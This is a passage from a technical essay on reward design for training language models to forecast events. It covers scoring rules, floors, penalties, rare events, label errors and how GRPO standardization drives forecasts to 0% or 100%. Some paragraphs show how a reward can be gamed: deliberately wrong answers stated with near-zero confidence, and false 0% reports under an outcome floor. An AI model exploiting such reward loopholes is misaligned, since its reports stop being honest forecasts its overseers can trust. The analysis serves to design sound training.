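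The rules do differ for groups as spread out as that one, but the log reward isn't always noisier. The table shows the average advantage divided by its standard deviation for the lowest and highest of the eight forecasts, with the forecasts held fixed and a true probability of 4%. Training should discourage both of these forecasts.

| Forecast | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.135 | −0.034 | −0.024 |
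| 10% | −0.020 | −0.124 | −0.132 |

At a ratio of 0.1, it takes about 100 independent outcomes for the effect to equal its standard error. By that measure, detecting that 0.1% is a bad answer takes about 55 outcomes with the log reward and nearly 900 with Brier. For the 10% answer, it takes more than 2,500 with the log reward and about 65 with Brier. The log reward therefore gives a clearer signal than Brier against the overconfident forecast and a fainter one against the overcautious forecast, so it is not noisier in general.

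### Large updates in a shared batch

The practical difficulty arises when one optimizer combines many questions. On an ordinary question with a true probability of 30%, the eight rollouts might forecast 20%, 25%, 25%, 30%, 30%, 35%, 35% and 40%. The sum of the squared advantages roughly measures how much a question contributes to the gradient, if the rollouts' gradients are about equally long and point in unrelated directions. By this measure, the earlier question with a surprising yes contributes as much as 97 ordinary questions under the log reward, but only about as much as one under Brier.

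In a batch of 32 questions, that one outcome would supply about three quarters of the total under the log reward and 3% under Brier. The training step under the log reward would therefore mostly reflect a single event. As the previous calculation showed, such a step might be informative on average, but the direction of any one step also depends on accidental features of eight pieces of text.

Gradient clipping limits the damage from the surprising question but also weakens the influence of the other questions in the batch. It sets a maximum length for the whole batch's gradient (1.0 in Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket runs) and scales down any gradient that exceeds it. If the maximum equaled the usual length of a log-reward gradient, the surprising question would cut the influence of the other 31 by about half in that step.

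Clipping also affects the two outcomes unequally. When the true probability is 4%, a rollout that forecasts 0.1% has a negative average advantage only because one large loss outweighs 24 small gains. If clipping cut that loss to less than a third of its size and left the gains unchanged, the average would become positive and training would favor the overconfident forecast. The Brier score can have the same problem in principle, but its updates are more even in size, so clipping is less selective.

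AdamW divides each step by a running estimate of gradient size that has a longer memory. With the common setting that Turtel and colleagues used, this estimate averages over roughly the last thousand steps, so one very large gradient can make the following steps smaller.

When a group's forecasts cluster tightly around 30%, log advantages are 2.4 times as large as Brier advantages, and around 5% they are more than ten times as large. With plain gradient steps, a learning rate tuned for Brier may therefore be too high for the log reward. If a run becomes unstable when only the reward is changed, that shows the log reward is unstable with those settings, but not that it is unstable in general.

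### Mantic's experience

The forecasting company Mantic faced this choice when it trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison describe the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines, whose training service, Tinker, they used. They trained the model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", dating from August 2024 to December 2025, which another language-model pipeline had generated. Before training, research agents gathered information on each question, and Mantic stored the resulting summaries as fixed prompts.

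The model described when the event might next occur by combining several weighted scenarios, each with its own distribution over time. A program then used this to calculate the probability that the event would occur before the date in the question. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward, with eight rollouts per question and batches of 64. It centered advantages on the group mean but did not standardize them.

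Mantic tested the model on questions from the second-quarter 2025 AI tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. It used a rescaled log score, on which always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of yes outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading general models in the test. This is a rise of 0.05 in the average natural-log score. A version without the prepared research and the scenario tools gained about 3 points instead of 7. The best five-sample combination that Mantic found used two samples from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

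The training questions cover the period of the test tournament and some time after it, so they may have given the model hints about how that period turned out. Turtel and colleagues ruled this out in their Polymarket work by dating every test forecast after the last training question had resolved. The overlap matters more for the size of Mantic's gain than for what Mantic observed about the rewards.

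Jeen and Aitchison report that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. They suggest that this "could be" because Brier's bounded scores lower the variance of the gradient. Their observation is useful first-hand experience, but the post has no training curves for the log reward, no count of failed runs and no test that isolates variance from the other differences between the rewards, so the explanation is untested.

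Two other details in the same account complicate the explanation. Mantic found that batches larger than 64 tended to destabilize training, although larger batches normally reduce gradient variance. It also identified another source of instability, unrelated to the scoring rule. Open-source training setups often sample answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same text, which biases the gradient. Mantic found this discrepancy smaller on Tinker and corrected for the remainder by reweighting the advantages.

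The format of the model's forecasts may also have mattered. A model that types a percentage seldom goes far below 1%, but a combination of distributions over time can yield a probability of one in a million if every scenario puts the event after the deadline. If the event then happened before the deadline, the log score would be −13.8 without a floor. Mantic does not mention a floor for its log runs. Using one might have changed the result of the comparison, since Turtel and colleagues trained the same base model on the log reward with a floor of 0.001, and the run finished without trouble.

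### What a floor does to the incentives

In the eight-rollout example, a floor of 0.1% makes no difference because the lowest forecast is already 0.1%, but without the floor a forecast of 0.01% would have had an advantage of −5.3. A floor of 1% would change the lowest forecast's advantage from −3.33 to −1.31. However, all forecasts below the floor get the same reward. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which uses a clipped log score to train models to state their confidence in their answers, acknowledges that its own small clipping constant has this effect.

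How the program applies the floor also matters. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent that searches the news and forecasts the same event on several dates. Their main reward is the Brier score, but in runs with the log score they raise the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.001 whenever it is lower, and leave the other probability unchanged. They prove that the log score is no longer proper with this change.

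To put numbers on their counterexample, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05%. If it happens, the honest forecast of 0.05% and a forecast of 0% both receive the floor score of −6.9. If it doesn't happen, the honest forecast scores ln 0.9995, or −0.0005, and the 0% forecast scores 0, so reporting 0% never scores worse and nearly always scores slightly better.

Setting the two expected scores equal shows that reporting 0% scores better than an honest report whenever the true probability is below about 0.27%, which is the floor multiplied by e. The gain is at most about 0.001 per question, so a model would need a great deal of training to exploit it. But a forecast of exactly 0% is useless to anyone who must bet on it or combine it with other evidence.

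Turtel and colleagues instead apply their limits to the forecast. A forecast of 0% is then scored as 0.1% under both outcomes, so a forecaster gains nothing by misreporting. When the true probability is below the floor, the honest report ties with every other report below the floor, so the rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper. This version takes the same amount of code and is better for anyone who needs a floor.

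The Brier score needs no floor, as Ye and colleagues point out. A rule can also put more weight near 0 and 1 than Brier does and still have bounded scores. In the beta family of Buja and colleagues, the weight is proportional to p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1). Brier has α = β = 1, and the log rule is the limiting case where both are 0. With α = β = ½, the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which equals Brier's at 50% and is five times as large at 1%. This rule is strictly proper up to the endpoints, and its scores span only π/2, or about 1.57. In the eight-rollout example, the 0.1% forecast would have an advantage of −0.32 after a yes, compared with −0.085 under Brier and −3.33 under the log rule. Turtel and colleagues tried two beta rules whose weight instead falls to zero at both ends.

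### Unreadable answers and other added rewards

The reward for a rollout without a usable number has to fit the scoring rule's scale. The Brier penalty of −1, for example, would be too mild for the log rule, which scores a forecast below −1 whenever it gave the actual outcome a probability below 37%. If the unlikely event in the example happened, a rollout without a usable number would get a higher reward than any of the eight forecasts.

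The penalties Turtel and colleagues chose avoid this, but their effects are uneven. The next table shows the advantage an unreadable answer receives when it replaces the 0.1% rollout.

| Rule | Penalty | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −8 | −4.28 | −6.95 |
| Brier | −1 | −0.087 | −0.87 |
| Spherical | 0 | −0.048 | −0.87 |

When the event happens, the Brier and spherical rules penalize the unreadable answer barely more than the 0.1% forecast. When it doesn't happen, the unreadable answer dominates the group under all three rules. It lowers the mean reward under the log rule so far that the other seven rollouts all have advantages of about +1, differing by less than 0.1. The model then learns from the question to write a readable number, but learns very little about which number to write. This does no harm when unreadable answers are rare, but a model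 that often fails to produce a number will be slow to learn forecasting until it can do so reliably.

Turtel and colleagues gave missing forecasts a penalty of −1 in their Polymarket training. In evaluation they used a milder penalty, a Brier loss of 0.25, which is the same as the loss for an answer of 50%. If the milder penalty were used in training, giving no forecast would score as well as an honest forecast on a question with even odds, and better on average than any poorly calibrated forecast with an expected loss above 0.25.

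Partial penalties for bad formatting are another option. Ye and colleagues check whether an answer is in the required format, whether its probabilities are numbers and whether they add up to nearly 1, and deduct up to 1 point for failures. They prove that such deductions leave the best policy unchanged, provided some policy forecasts optimally and passes all the checks. The proof doesn't cover the training process, where the size of the deduction relative to the score again matters. Their Brier scores cover a range of 2, because they add up the squared errors over all outcomes, so a full deduction is half that range but only about a seventh of the range of their floored log score. Unreadable answers nonetheless remained rare in their unstandardized runs, at 3 of 3,188 test forecasts after Brier training and 13 after log training.

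A bonus for correct answers needs the most care, because it can let a model earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus the log score of the confidence. A model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 if it tries its best and reports its confidence honestly. It gets almost 0 if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence near 0%. With a Brier score instead, trying its best and reporting honestly gives an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. In general, this expected reward is the square of the chance of being right, so it is never below zero.

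Damani and colleagues warned that models trained on calibration alone could use the same trick. Scaling down the log term helps. When it is multiplied by 0.1, deliberate failure raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is below roughly one in 8,000. The problem doesn't arise for yes-or-no forecasts, because the model can't influence whether the event happens.

### Signs of trouble

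Training can still be unstable with the Brier score. Turtel and colleagues used it in all their Polymarket runs and saw forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, answers that switched between English and Chinese, ungrammatical fragments and, in some cases, training collapse. They attributed the gibberish partly to rewards that failed to separate valid forecasts from invalid ones. They added a length limit, an early-stopping criterion, and a second scorer that deducted reward for nonsense, foreign-language passages and answers without an explanation. With these changes, the failures became less common, though some broken sentences remained.

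The share of forecasts at the floor deserves particular attention because a high share can be hard to reverse. If all eight rollouts on a question fall below 0.1%, they receive the same floored score, so the model learns nothing from the question even if the answer is yes. Forecasts that bunch together above the floor are less serious, but they also shrink the advantages, and the resulting small gradients can be mistaken for stability.

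For the optimizer, it helps to track the gradient norm before clipping, how often clipping takes effect, and how much of each batch's squared advantage comes from the question that contributes most. If one question regularly contributes most of the total, a lower learning rate or a higher floor is worth trying before changing the scoring rule. A growing gap between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training programs is a sign of the problem Mantic described, which no scoring rule will fix.

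Under the log rule, the training reward is a poor measure of progress. In a batch of 32 questions, the average reward falls by about 0.2 if all eight rollouts on one question forecast the floor probability and the event happens. That drop is four times the improvement in log score that Mantic's model achieved over its whole training run, so an improvement that small is visible only on a large, fixed set of held-out questions.

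## Rare events in a finite training run

In a training run, a model can learn about rare events mostly from the few that happen. The comparison by Turtel and colleagues covered at most 6,400 questions. If a tenth of them had concerned events with a true probability of 1%, about six of those 640 questions would have resolved yes. The scoring rule cannot increase that number, but it determines how much weight those events get relative to the rest of the training data.

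### A thousand questions at 1%

Suppose 1,000 independent questions each have a true probability of 1%. One forecaster always answers 1%, and another always answers 0.1%. The table shows the first forecaster's score minus the second's.

| Rule | Lead after a yes | Lead after a no | Expected total lead | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | +2.303 | −0.00905 | 14.1 | 7.3 | 1.93 |
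| Brier | +0.0179 | −0.000099 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 1.43 |
| Spherical | +0.0091 | −0.000051 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 1.42 |

The expected totals are 1,000 times the per-question losses given earlier for these two probabilities. The number of events has a standard deviation of about 3.15, and each extra event raises the total log lead by 2.31, so the lead has a standard deviation of about 7.3.

The last column shows that the log rule distinguishes the two forecasters only somewhat more reliably than the other rules do. The Brier rule would need about 1,800 questions to match the log rule's ratio. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) notes that all three rules rank forecasters identically on a single yes-or-no question. The rankings can differ only when scores are added across questions, and here each total depends only on how many of the 1,000 events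 happen.

| Events | Log lead | Brier lead | Spherical lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.1 | −0.045 | −0.023 |
| 5 | +2.5 | −0.009 | −0.005 |
| 10 | +14.1 | +0.081 | +0.041 |
| 15 | +25.6 | +0.171 | +0.087 |

The accurate forecaster scores better under the log rule if at least four events happen, and under the Brier and spherical rules if at least six do. With a true probability of 1%, the log rule therefore favors the less accurate forecaster in 1.0% of such sets of questions, and the Brier and spherical rules do so in 6.6%.

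Part of this advantage arises because the log rule requires fewer events to rank the higher forecast first. If the true probability were 0.1%, the log rule would rank the wrong forecaster first in 1.9% of sets, and Brier would do so in only 0.06%. But the log rule's two error rates add up to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% for Brier, and no other cutoff for the number of events gives a lower sum.

The rules differ far more in how large the lead is relative to score differences on other questions. Take the error used for comparison earlier, an answer of 60% when 50% is correct. Under the log rule, the lead from the 1,000 rare-event questions equals the score gained by correcting 689 such answers. Under the Brier rule it equals the gain from correcting eight, and under the spherical rule three.

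A single training update can change a model's forecasts on many questions at once. For example, an update might correct ten forecasts from 60% to 50% but also lower the forecasts on all 1,000 rare-event questions from a correct 1% to 0.1%. This would raise the total expected reward by 0.019 under the Brier rule and by 0.096 under the spherical rule, but lower it by 13.9 under the log rule. A model trained on the Brier or spherical reward could therefore easily learn to underestimate rare events.

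The timing of the events also makes learning harder. As in the earlier group of eight rollouts, each "no" outcome slightly favors the lowest forecasts, and only an occasional "yes" corrects this. If every question in a batch of 32 had a true probability of 1%, 72% of such batches would contain no event, so most updates would favor a forecast of 0.1% over the true 1%.

Real questions are also less independent than those in the example. One market crash can settle several questions about defaults, layoffs and central-bank meetings. If questions always resolved together in groups of five, the expected lead under the log rule would still be 14.1, but its standard deviation would rise to about 16. The number of separate events matters more than the number of questions. Ten events spread over the six subject areas in Turtel and colleagues' dataset would average fewer than two per area.

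Still rarer events need proportionally more questions. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% as reliably as in the example takes about 10,000 questions, because it again requires about ten events.

### One wrong answer in the data

If the resolver, the model that looks up what happened, records a yes for one of the 990 events that didn't happen, the accurate forecaster's lead rises by 2.31 under the log rule, 0.018 under Brier and 0.009 under the spherical rule. That is 16% of the expected lead under the log rule and 22% under the other two. But the mistake counts as much as 113 corrected 60% answers under the log rule, about two under Brier and less than one under the spherical rule.

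In the example, the mistake happens to help the better forecaster. If the true probability were 0.1%, three false yes answers would be enough to put the 1% forecaster ahead on average under the log rule, and it would take five under the Brier or spherical rule.

Frequent resolver mistakes change what the model learns under every rule. A proper reward has its highest expected value when the model forecasts the probability that the resolver *records* a yes. If the resolver records the wrong answer for 1% of true yeses and 1% of true noes, it records a yes for 1.98% of questions whose true probability is 1%. For questions whose true probability is 0.1%, the figure is 1.1%, eleven times too high. Questions with even odds stay at 50%. More training data doesn't help, because the larger dataset contains the same proportion of errors.

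False yes answers cause nearly all of this damage, because questions whose true answer is no are 99 times as common. Missing one real event in ten would lower the learned probability only from 1% to 0.9%. Someone checking the data by hand should therefore start with the yes answers for events that looked very unlikely. Checking only those answers introduces a small bias, because it removes errors in only one direction, but leaving those errors in would cause a much larger one.

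Turtel and colleagues excluded questions that they could not resolve unambiguously. This should reduce false answers, but it could also make rare events look rarer than they are if ambiguous cases are more often near-misses or real events than quiet non-events. This is plausible because the answer is usually clear when nothing happens, but when something does happen, people may dispute whether it was "official" or met the exact conditions.

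### Should small probabilities count for more?

The decision to guard against a rare event can depend on whether its probability is 1% or 0.1%. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $500 million. At 1% the expected loss is $5 million, so the precaution is worth taking, but at 0.1% the expected loss is $500,000, which is less than the precaution costs.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score because it handles such differences badly. He is concerned with people who use forecasts for decisions they can't specify in advance, and most people who train a general-purpose forecaster are in the same position. When the decision is known, he thinks it may be possible to judge forecasts by the decisions they lead to.

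Jewson's main example is an event with a true probability of 1 in 10 and two constant forecasts, 0 and 1 in 4. The forecast of 0 gets the better average Brier score, with an expected excess loss of 0.01 against 0.0225. Jewson calls this forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, whereas the other is merely inexact. The forecast of 0 also scores better when the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the other forecast is 1 in 400. He recommends using the likelihood instead, and the logarithm of the likelihood is the total log score.

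*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) states that, for any event with a true probability below 50%, Brier gives a forecast of 0 a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. But the paper also says Brier may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

When an event has a 10% chance of happening, an honest forecast of 10% earns a better Brier reward on average than either 0% or 25%, the two forecasts Jewson compares. He therefore overstates his case when he writes that Brier encourages forecasts of zero too much. But a model's rollouts during training often include no honest forecast, and if they contain only 0% and 25%, the Brier reward will on average make the 0% answer more likely.

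His example also makes the log rule look better than it is, because a forecast of zero scores minus infinity if the event happens. Under the log rule, even a 99% forecast for his 1-in-10 event would beat a 0% forecast, which is also counterintuitive. His point still holds if 1% replaces the zero. The expected log loss is then 0.144 for the 1% forecast and 0.072 for the 25% forecast, while Brier still gives the 1% forecast the better score.

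The log rule also does not penalize errors by the same factor equally, though Jewson's appeal to fractional differences might suggest that it does. If the truth is 1%, an answer of 0.1% has the same expected log loss as one of about 3.7%, and the same expected Brier loss as one of 1.9%. Relative to underestimates, the log rule penalizes overestimates much less than Brier does, but it still penalizes a tenfold overestimate more than a tenfold underestimate.

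Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the log score as the only score that is additive, strictly proper and dependent only on what was observed. The last requirement, known as locality, rules out no scores on a yes-or-no question, because the probability of one outcome determines that of the other.

More useful here is his result that, for a single event, the Brier score is a second-order approximation of the log score. Let the probability given to the actual outcome be ½ + d. Expanding the logarithm around 50% gives

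ln(½ + d) ≈ ln ½ + 2d − 2d²

If an event happens after a forecast of ½ + d, the log score is approximately −ln 2 + 2d − 2d² when d is small. Twice the Brier reward is −½ + 2d − 2d², which differs from this only by a constant. The approximation is good near 50% and fails near zero. If the event happens, the true log scores of a 1% and a 0.1% forecast differ by 2.30, but the approximation puts them only 0.036 apart.

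Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objects that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between tiny probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of one in a million, another gives it one in a billion, and it happens, their log scores differ by 6.9. Forecasts of 0.1% and 100% would differ by the same amount, although both forecasters had in effect ruled the event out. Their Brier scores are almost identical.

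Supporters of the log score can reply that the event should almost never happen if either number was reasonable. When the true probability is one in a million, reporting one in a billion reduces the expected log score by only about 0.000006. Large penalties fall mostly on forecasters who give tiny probabilities to events that aren't so unlikely.

But this reply assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. If the resolver wrongly records a yes on one question in a thousand, one-in-a-million events will appear to happen about a thousand times too often, and the size of the penalty will depend on how small a probability the model happened to give. Selten's objection is therefore stronger for automatically resolved training data than for weather records. A floor removes most of the problem by scoring all forecasts below it alike, and there is little reason to set it below the resolver's false-yes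 rate.

Selten also wanted a score to be neutral, meaning that swapping the true and reported probabilities leaves the expected loss unchanged. Bickel explains that this symmetry distinguishes the Brier rule from the others.

A neutral score is useful for comparing two theories without favoring either, but less useful for someone deciding whether to pay $1 million for the precaution against a $500 million loss. If they believe the probability of the loss is 0.1% when it is 1%, they skip the precaution and are $4 million worse off on average than if they had taken it. If they believe it is 1% when it is 0.1%, they pay $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. The first mistake costs eight times as much as the second, so they have no reason to want a score that penalizes both equally.

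Bickel also cites an earlier argument by Robert Winkler for the log rule. Of the three rules, only the log rule is consistent with Bayes factors, which compare the probabilities two forecasters gave the observed results. If five events happen in the 1,000-question example, that result is about 12 times as probable under a forecast of 1% as under 0.1%, but the Brier rule gives the 0.1% forecaster the better total. Someone who shares Selten's view can answer that the score should measure distance from the truth, and 0.1% is closer than 1% to the observed frequency of 0.5%.

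Researchers who work with rare events have tended to side with Jewson. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses the log score partly because it is more sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1 and matches the loss used in training. In many comparisons, though, the choice of score makes little difference. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) compared several prediction methods under both scores. Extreme predictions made the log score vary much more under some conditions, but the conclusions were largely the same.

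For forecasts between about 0.1% and 1%, the argument for extra weight is stronger than the argument against it, provided the outcome labels are reliable. Below about 0.1%, few training sets have enough events or clean enough labels to justify the extra weight.

### Getting more from the tail

The most direct remedy is to train on more questions about rare events. Each new question adds information under any rule, but at a 1% event rate, getting one event takes about a hundred questions, or eight hundred rollouts at eight per question. Adding questions also does little to change the balance between rare events and questions near 50% under Brier. A Brier-trained model would need about 85 times as many rare-event questions to give rare events the same relative weight as the log reward does.

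Multiplying the Brier reward on rare-event questions by 85 would have a similar effect on the balance without adding questions. The reward remains proper as long as the multiplier depends only on what is known before the model answers, such as the type of question or an earlier market price. If it depended on the model's own forecast, the model could raise its expected reward by misreporting. However, the multiplier adds no information and brings back the large, infrequent updates that make some developers avoid the log reward.

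A rule that puts more weight on low probabilities makes the same trade-off. The bounded beta rule with α = β = ½ is a compromise between the Brier and log rules. In the 1,000-question example, the accurate forecaster's lead counts for as much as correcting 72 answers of 60% under this rule, compared with eight under the Brier rule and 689 under the log rule.

Turtel and colleagues' Beta(2,8) rule emphasizes low probabilities, but its weight peaks at 12.5% and falls toward zero below that. When both rules have the same total weight, Beta(2,8) gives less weight than Brier to probabilities below about 1.5%. It therefore suits someone who cares about the difference between 5% and 15% rather than the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

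Shao and colleagues trained language models to generate text and wanted them to leave a little probability on every wrong option. In their example with 100 options, each of the 99 wrong ones should get 0.1%. Setting all 99 to zero lowers the expected Brier score only from 0.8119 to 0.8020 and the expected spherical score only from 0.9011 to 0.9010. They observed that training could ignore these small probabilities.

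They added a log penalty for any option scored below the intended minimum. The combined score stays strictly proper because they had set the targets themselves and knew that none was below that minimum. In forecasting, the true probability may be below it. If a reward penalized every forecast below 0.5% regardless of the outcome, a model whose honest forecast was 0.1% would have an incentive to report a higher number.

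A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and check the rare-event forecasts separately. The simplest check is to compare the sum of these forecasts with the number of events that occur. If a model forecasts 0.1% on each of 1,000 questions, the expected number of events is one, so ten would show clearly that its forecasts are too low. Standard calibration measures can miss this. Expected calibration error sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Turtel and colleagues use ten bins, so every forecast below 10% falls into the same one. If a tenth of all forecasts were 0.1% instead of 1%, the error would increase by less than 0.001.

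The check needs a large, separate set of questions. Turtel and colleagues held out 965. If a tenth of those asked about events with a true probability of 1%, the chance that none of the events happened would be nearly 40%. If the model fails the check, a correction fitted afterward can raise all its small forecasts, but it can't separate a 1% event from a 0.1% event when the model gives both the same number.

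Deliberately overstating rare risks is a poor substitute for any of this. The forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center, notes that over-forecasting may be justified when a miss has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. Because quadratic scores penalize over-forecasting harshly, the guide suggests a measure such as the hit rate, the share of events that the forecaster predicted. As a training reward, the hit rate would teach a model to predict fog every day. It is better to train the model to report its actual estimate, say 3%, and let the airport take precautions whenever the forecast reaches 2%.

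### Choosing questions by their outcome

If a developer makes up for scarce events by dropping most of the questions that ended in no, the model learns too high a probability. Suppose the developer keeps all ten of the example's 1,000 questions that ended in yes, but only 90 of the 990 that ended in no. One in ten of the remaining questions ended in yes, so every strictly proper rule gives the highest average reward to a forecast of 10% instead of 1%.

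In general, if the developer keeps every yes and a fraction k of the no answers, a true probability q becomes

q / (q + k(1 − q))

This multiplies the odds by 1/k, which is 11 in the example. A probability of 0.1% becomes about 1.1%, and 50% becomes about 92%. The distortion affects every kind of question from which the developer dropped "no" answers, including those that had plenty of events.

A developer who knows k can recover the original probabilities after training by dividing the model's odds by 11, provided the model learned the distorted probabilities accurately. The written reasoning would still support the inflated number, which is awkward if people will read it. The developer could instead multiply the advantages on the retained no questions by 11 during training. This restores the right average reward but makes the updates noisier, because each of those 90 questions now represents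 11.

Choosing questions by features known before they resolve causes no such shift. If a developer adds a thousand questions about sovereign defaults or volcanic eruptions and keeps all of them regardless of outcome, the best forecast on each question is still its true probability.

Selection by outcome can also happen unintentionally. Someone who writes questions after reading the news will tend to ask about things that happened, because news stories are rarely about things that didn't. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by writing each question from information available at its cutoff date, before anyone knew the answer.

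## How reward standardization can undo a proper rule

Even with a strictly proper reward, the model learns only from advantages, and the training algorithm can distort the reward while computing them. The original GRPO computes each advantage as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can make 0% or 100% the best answer to almost every yes-or-no question, whichever proper rule supplies the reward.

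### Why GRPO divides

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to improve mathematical reasoning. Rescaling advantages was already common in reinforcement learning, and it keeps updates at a similar size whatever the units of the reward. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that other methods usually compute the standard deviation over a whole batch, while GRPO computes it separately for each question.

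Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard math problems. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, the standard deviation of its right-or-wrong rewards is 0.33, compared with 0.50 when it solves half. The division gives the harder problem about 1.5 times as much weight. Liu and colleagues call this a "question-level difficulty bias". Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division and GRPO's division by answer length, which penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones.

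For right-or-wrong rewards, the bias is fairly mild. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that training with or without the division leads to the same endpoint, a model that solves every problem, and that only the emphasis during training differs. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that under mild conditions the division speeds up convergence because it adapts the step size to each prompt. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, though, they found no statistically significant difference between the normalization schemes.

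A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, so dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies all the advantages on that problem by the same positive number. A forecasting question can resolve yes or no, and the rewards usually have a different standard deviation in each case.

### Rollouts that are close together

When a group's forecasts are close to their mean p, a rollout that differs from the mean by d has an advantage of about d × (y − p) × w(p) before the division. If s is the standard deviation of the forecasts, the standard deviation of the rewards is about s × |y − p| × w(p). Dividing one by the other leaves

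d/s after a yes

−d/s after a no

The weight function cancels, and so does the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Every proper rule therefore gives the same advantages, which are positive for the higher forecasts if the event happened and for the lower forecasts if it didn't. With a true probability of q, the average advantage is

q × d/s − (1 − q) × d/s = (2q − 1) × d/s

Without the division, the average is d × (q − p) × w(p), which falls to zero when the forecasts reach the true probability. The division removes p from the formula, so higher forecasts have the advantage whenever q is above one half, however high the forecasts already are, and lower forecasts have it whenever q is below one half.

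Suppose the true probability is 70% and four rollouts forecast 67%, 69%, 71% and 73%. The table shows their average advantages, calculated exactly.

| Forecast | Brier, mean subtracted only | Log, standardized | Brier, standardized | Spherical, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.0004 | −0.55 | −0.56 | −0.57 |
| 69% | +0.0004 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 71% | +0.0004 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
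| 73% | −0.0004 | +0.52 | +0.51 | +0.50 |

With only the mean subtracted, the Brier reward favors the two forecasts nearest to 70%. After standardization, all three rules favor 73% the most, and by nearly the same amount. Training makes 73% more common, so the next group of rollouts is centered a little higher, but the push upward is as strong as before. The push stops only when the rollouts all give the same number or reach the top of the scale. Forecasts also drift to the top when the true probability is 55%, though the push is a quarter as strong, and they drift to zero when it is 30%.

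The improper linear score from the first section, which equals the probability given to what happened, has the same advantages up to a constant factor. Standardization therefore makes every proper rule equivalent to the linear score when rollouts are close together.

The problem can be hard to notice early in training. If a model starts at 50% on a question whose true probability is 70%, the standardized reward raises its forecast, and its scores improve until the forecast passes 70%.

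The result is similar for more widely spread groups. In the earlier example of eight rollouts with forecasts between 0.1% and 10%, the 0.1% forecast's loss after a yes was 73 times its gain after a no under the log rule, and nearly 30 times under the other two. Standardization reduces this ratio to about 1.7 under all three. If the true probability is 4%, standardization changes the 0.1% forecast's average advantage under the log rule from −0.09 to +1.28, the highest in the group. Someone who chose the log reward because it discourages overconfidence about rare events would lose that benefit.

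### Bereket and Leskovec's experiments

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained forecasters with and without the division, using the log score as the reward. Their first experiment had 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A minimal model learned to choose one of 99 answers, from 1% to 99%, for each category.

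With standard GRPO, the model ended up forecasting 1% for categories with true probabilities below 50% and 99% for those above, as the formula predicts. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, which is about what such a collapse should produce, because true probabilities spread evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, 24 points below 99%. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the error was 0.002.

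In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of real laboratory experiments. Each question asked whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity in cells. They also tested two other algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts, and PPO subtracts a prediction from a separately trained critic.

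| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | AUC-ROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Accuracy, defined here as the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, barely changes, so a team that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. AUC-ROC falls somewhat, because a model that pushes its forecasts to 0% or 100% can no longer rank a 60% event below a 90% one.

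Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out another possible cause, the limit these algorithms place on how much one update can change the probability of a text. In the simulation, the results were nearly the same with a loose limit, a very tight limit or none.

The figure of 0.292 is probably worse than a careful developer would see. The GRPO run's score on validation questions began to fall early, but the two researchers evaluated a late checkpoint to see where training would end up. They did not train with the Brier score, but they estimated its advantages numerically, found a similar bias and conjectured that other strictly proper rules would behave the same way. The formula above shows that this is true when rollouts are close together.

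### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

The group mean also depends on the outcome, but subtracting it does no harm, because every rollout on the question loses the same amount.

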